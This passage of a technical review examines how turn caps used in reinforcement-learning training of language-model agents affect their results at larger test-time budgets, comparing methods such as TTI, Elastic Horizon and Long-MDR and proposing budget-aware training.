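| Training cap | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
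|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| TTI schedule | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| ScalingInter-RL schedule | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The adaptive cap did best in all four comparisons and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld. Its lead over the next-best method was 10.3 points for the larger model on AppWorld, but only 2.2 to 3.1 points in the other three. These smaller leads could come from chance differences between training runs.

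The results for the schedules are less consistent. For the larger model on AppWorld, the TTI schedule did worse than a fixed cap of 50, whereas Shen and colleagues found the reverse on web tasks. For the smaller model on BFCL, it did worse than both fixed caps. A rising cap therefore does not reliably improve on a well-chosen fixed one.

### A research agent with up to 75 turns

*Long-MDR* raised the cap further. It trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent with a cap of 25 turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. It started with a lower cap partly to save time. Collecting the 512 runs for one training step took about 15 minutes under the 25-turn cap and an average of 25 minutes under the higher caps.

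The developers changed more than the cap. A larger model guided the agent's word choices for the first five steps. Later, when the agent's behaviour had become too uniform and its rewards had stopped rising, the developers went back to the version saved at step 20 and continued with a stronger incentive for varied output. The final scores reflect all these changes.

The agent also used far fewer turns than the caps allowed. It averaged 14.3 tool calls per run in the first five training steps and 21.7 in the last five, still below the first cap of 25. An average of 21.7 means that at most 29% of runs reached 75 calls, and the true share was probably much smaller. Incorrect runs used more calls than correct ones at every training step.

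For comparison, *Long-MDR* trained another agent with a cap of 75 turns from the start. Its accuracy was initially about the same as that of an agent with a cap of 25, then declined. This is weak evidence against a long initial cap, because the agent with the cap of 25 declined too. Both agents kept the larger model's guidance for longer than the main agent did, which may have caused both declines. The comparison suggests that the extra turns brought little benefit early in training.

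The main agent's results at two test limits are more relevant to the use of longer budgets. On BrowseComp-V³, a set of browsing questions that require visual evidence, it scored 35.7% with 50 turns and 42.3% with 75. The 6.6-point difference suggests that the agent made good use of turns 51 to 75, but it had already trained with 75 turns. Some of the gain may also have come from public answer pages, because *Long-MDR* describes blocking them only for the formal evaluation at 50 turns.

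### Few of these agents had more steps than in training

The table compares each agent's largest training cap with the limit in its tests.

| Agent | Training cap | Test limit | Tested above its largest cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, short cap | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, long cap | 30 | 30 | No |
| TTI | 10 to 30 | 30 | No |
| ScalingInter-RL | Rising | Several | Unclear |
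| Elastic Horizon | Adaptive, below 50 | Probably 50 | Probably |
| Long-MDR | 25 to 75 | 50 and 75 | No |

The agent trained with a fixed cap of 10 steps is the only clear case. When tested with 30 steps, it still did better than the untrained model, so the short cap did not ruin its performance at the larger budget. But Shen and colleagues did not also test it with 10 steps, so we don't know how much it gained from the other 20. The gain may have been small, since the agent's runs became shorter throughout training.

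Xi and colleagues varied the turn limit at test time. All the models, including the untrained ones, improved with more turns, and the trained agent stayed ahead. However, their experimental settings list one maximum per environment rather than the cap for each training phase, so it is unclear whether any test went beyond the largest training cap.

If *Elastic Horizon* tested all its agents with the benchmarks' limit of 50 steps, its own agent was allowed more steps in the tests than at the end of training. But the paper reports each agent's score at only one limit, so its own agent's high scores may come entirely from better training.

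So none of these methods has published scores both at its largest cap and above it. The CANOPY agent, which trained with a fixed cap, still shows the clearest gain from going beyond a training cap on long agent tasks. Pu and colleagues chose that cap to cover the successful runs on hard tasks in a pilot, and *Elastic Horizon* does something similar automatically. This gives some reason to hope that an agent trained with an adaptive cap could also use a larger budget.

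Researchers could test this without new training by taking the final TTI agent's runs that reached 30 steps and letting them continue to 60 or 90.

### Training with several budgets

A more direct approach is to vary the step cap throughout training, so that the agent practises with both short and long budgets. With a rising schedule, the longest cap comes last, and training under it can overwrite what the agent learned under shorter ones.

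Varying the cap may not be enough if the agent has no information about it. In the earlier GRPO example, the cap cut off four long runs, three of which would have been correct. Their average advantage was −0.58 with the cap and +0.26 without it. If half of the groups have the cap, the long runs average −0.16, so training still makes them less likely. In this example, training makes long runs more likely only if fewer than about 31% of the groups have the cap.

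The remedy is to tell the agent its step budget. It can then learn to finish quickly when the budget is small and continue when it is large, because its input differs between the two cases. Shen and colleagues' prompts do not mention the budget, so the TTI agent could not learn to adjust its behaviour to the budget.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* follows this approach. Stating the budget also lets testers change it during a test without retraining, which they can't do if the agent has learned its cap only from rewards.

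Zavidnyi and colleagues found only limited support for the idea. Their reasoning model trained with a stated 4K-token budget recovered some accuracy when they removed the budget statement, but most of the loss remained.

That model was trained with only one budget, so training gave it no incentive to adapt its behaviour to others. A better test would train one model with budgets of 4K, 16K and 64K in random order, stating the budget each time, and a second model with the same caps left unstated. It would then evaluate both models at 64K and at a larger budget not used in training. Good results at 64K alone would show only that the model had learned to work within the budgets it was trained on.

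### Keeping long successful runs

A third approach is to include successes longer than the usual cap in training. Avoiding penalties for long runs does not achieve this. Shen and colleagues' method ignores failures, so it never directly discourages hitting the cap, but the runs of the agent capped at 10 steps still became shorter because every run it imitated had finished within 10 steps. Masking truncated runs was also not enough in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments.

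TTI stores past runs and samples recent ones more often. The k-th of D stored runs has a weight of k/D, so the newest has a weight of 1 and one halfway through the store has a weight of 0.5. This favours runs collected after the cap has risen. But the successful runs it stores can be no longer than the largest cap.

*Long-MDR* changes the reward as well. It subtracts 0.1 from failed runs with fewer than three tool calls, which discourages the agent from giving up early. It also subtracts 0.1 for repeated searches, so that the agent does not fill its turns with the same query. It does not penalize length itself. These penalties address two ways of failing to use a budget, but *Long-MDR* did not test their effect separately.

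Developers could obtain successful runs longer than the cap by letting a small random share of runs continue past it. In the GRPO example, suppose one of the four long runs continues to the end and the update leaves out the other three. If the continued run is correct, it joins the two correct short runs, so three of the five remaining runs are correct. The continued run then has an advantage of +0.82, and the short runs average −0.20. If it is wrong, the signs reverse. Three in four of the long runs would be correct, so the continued run has an expected advantage of +0.41, and training favours long runs here, as it would without a cap.

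Letting some training rollouts run longer could add only a modest amount of computation. Tang and colleagues' GRPO run took roughly 880,000 turns under a cap of 60. Letting a random tenth of the rollouts continue to 150 turns would add at most about 152,000 turns, or 17%. Computation could increase by more than 17%, because later turns have a longer history to process, but it would still increase much less than if every rollout were given 150 turns.
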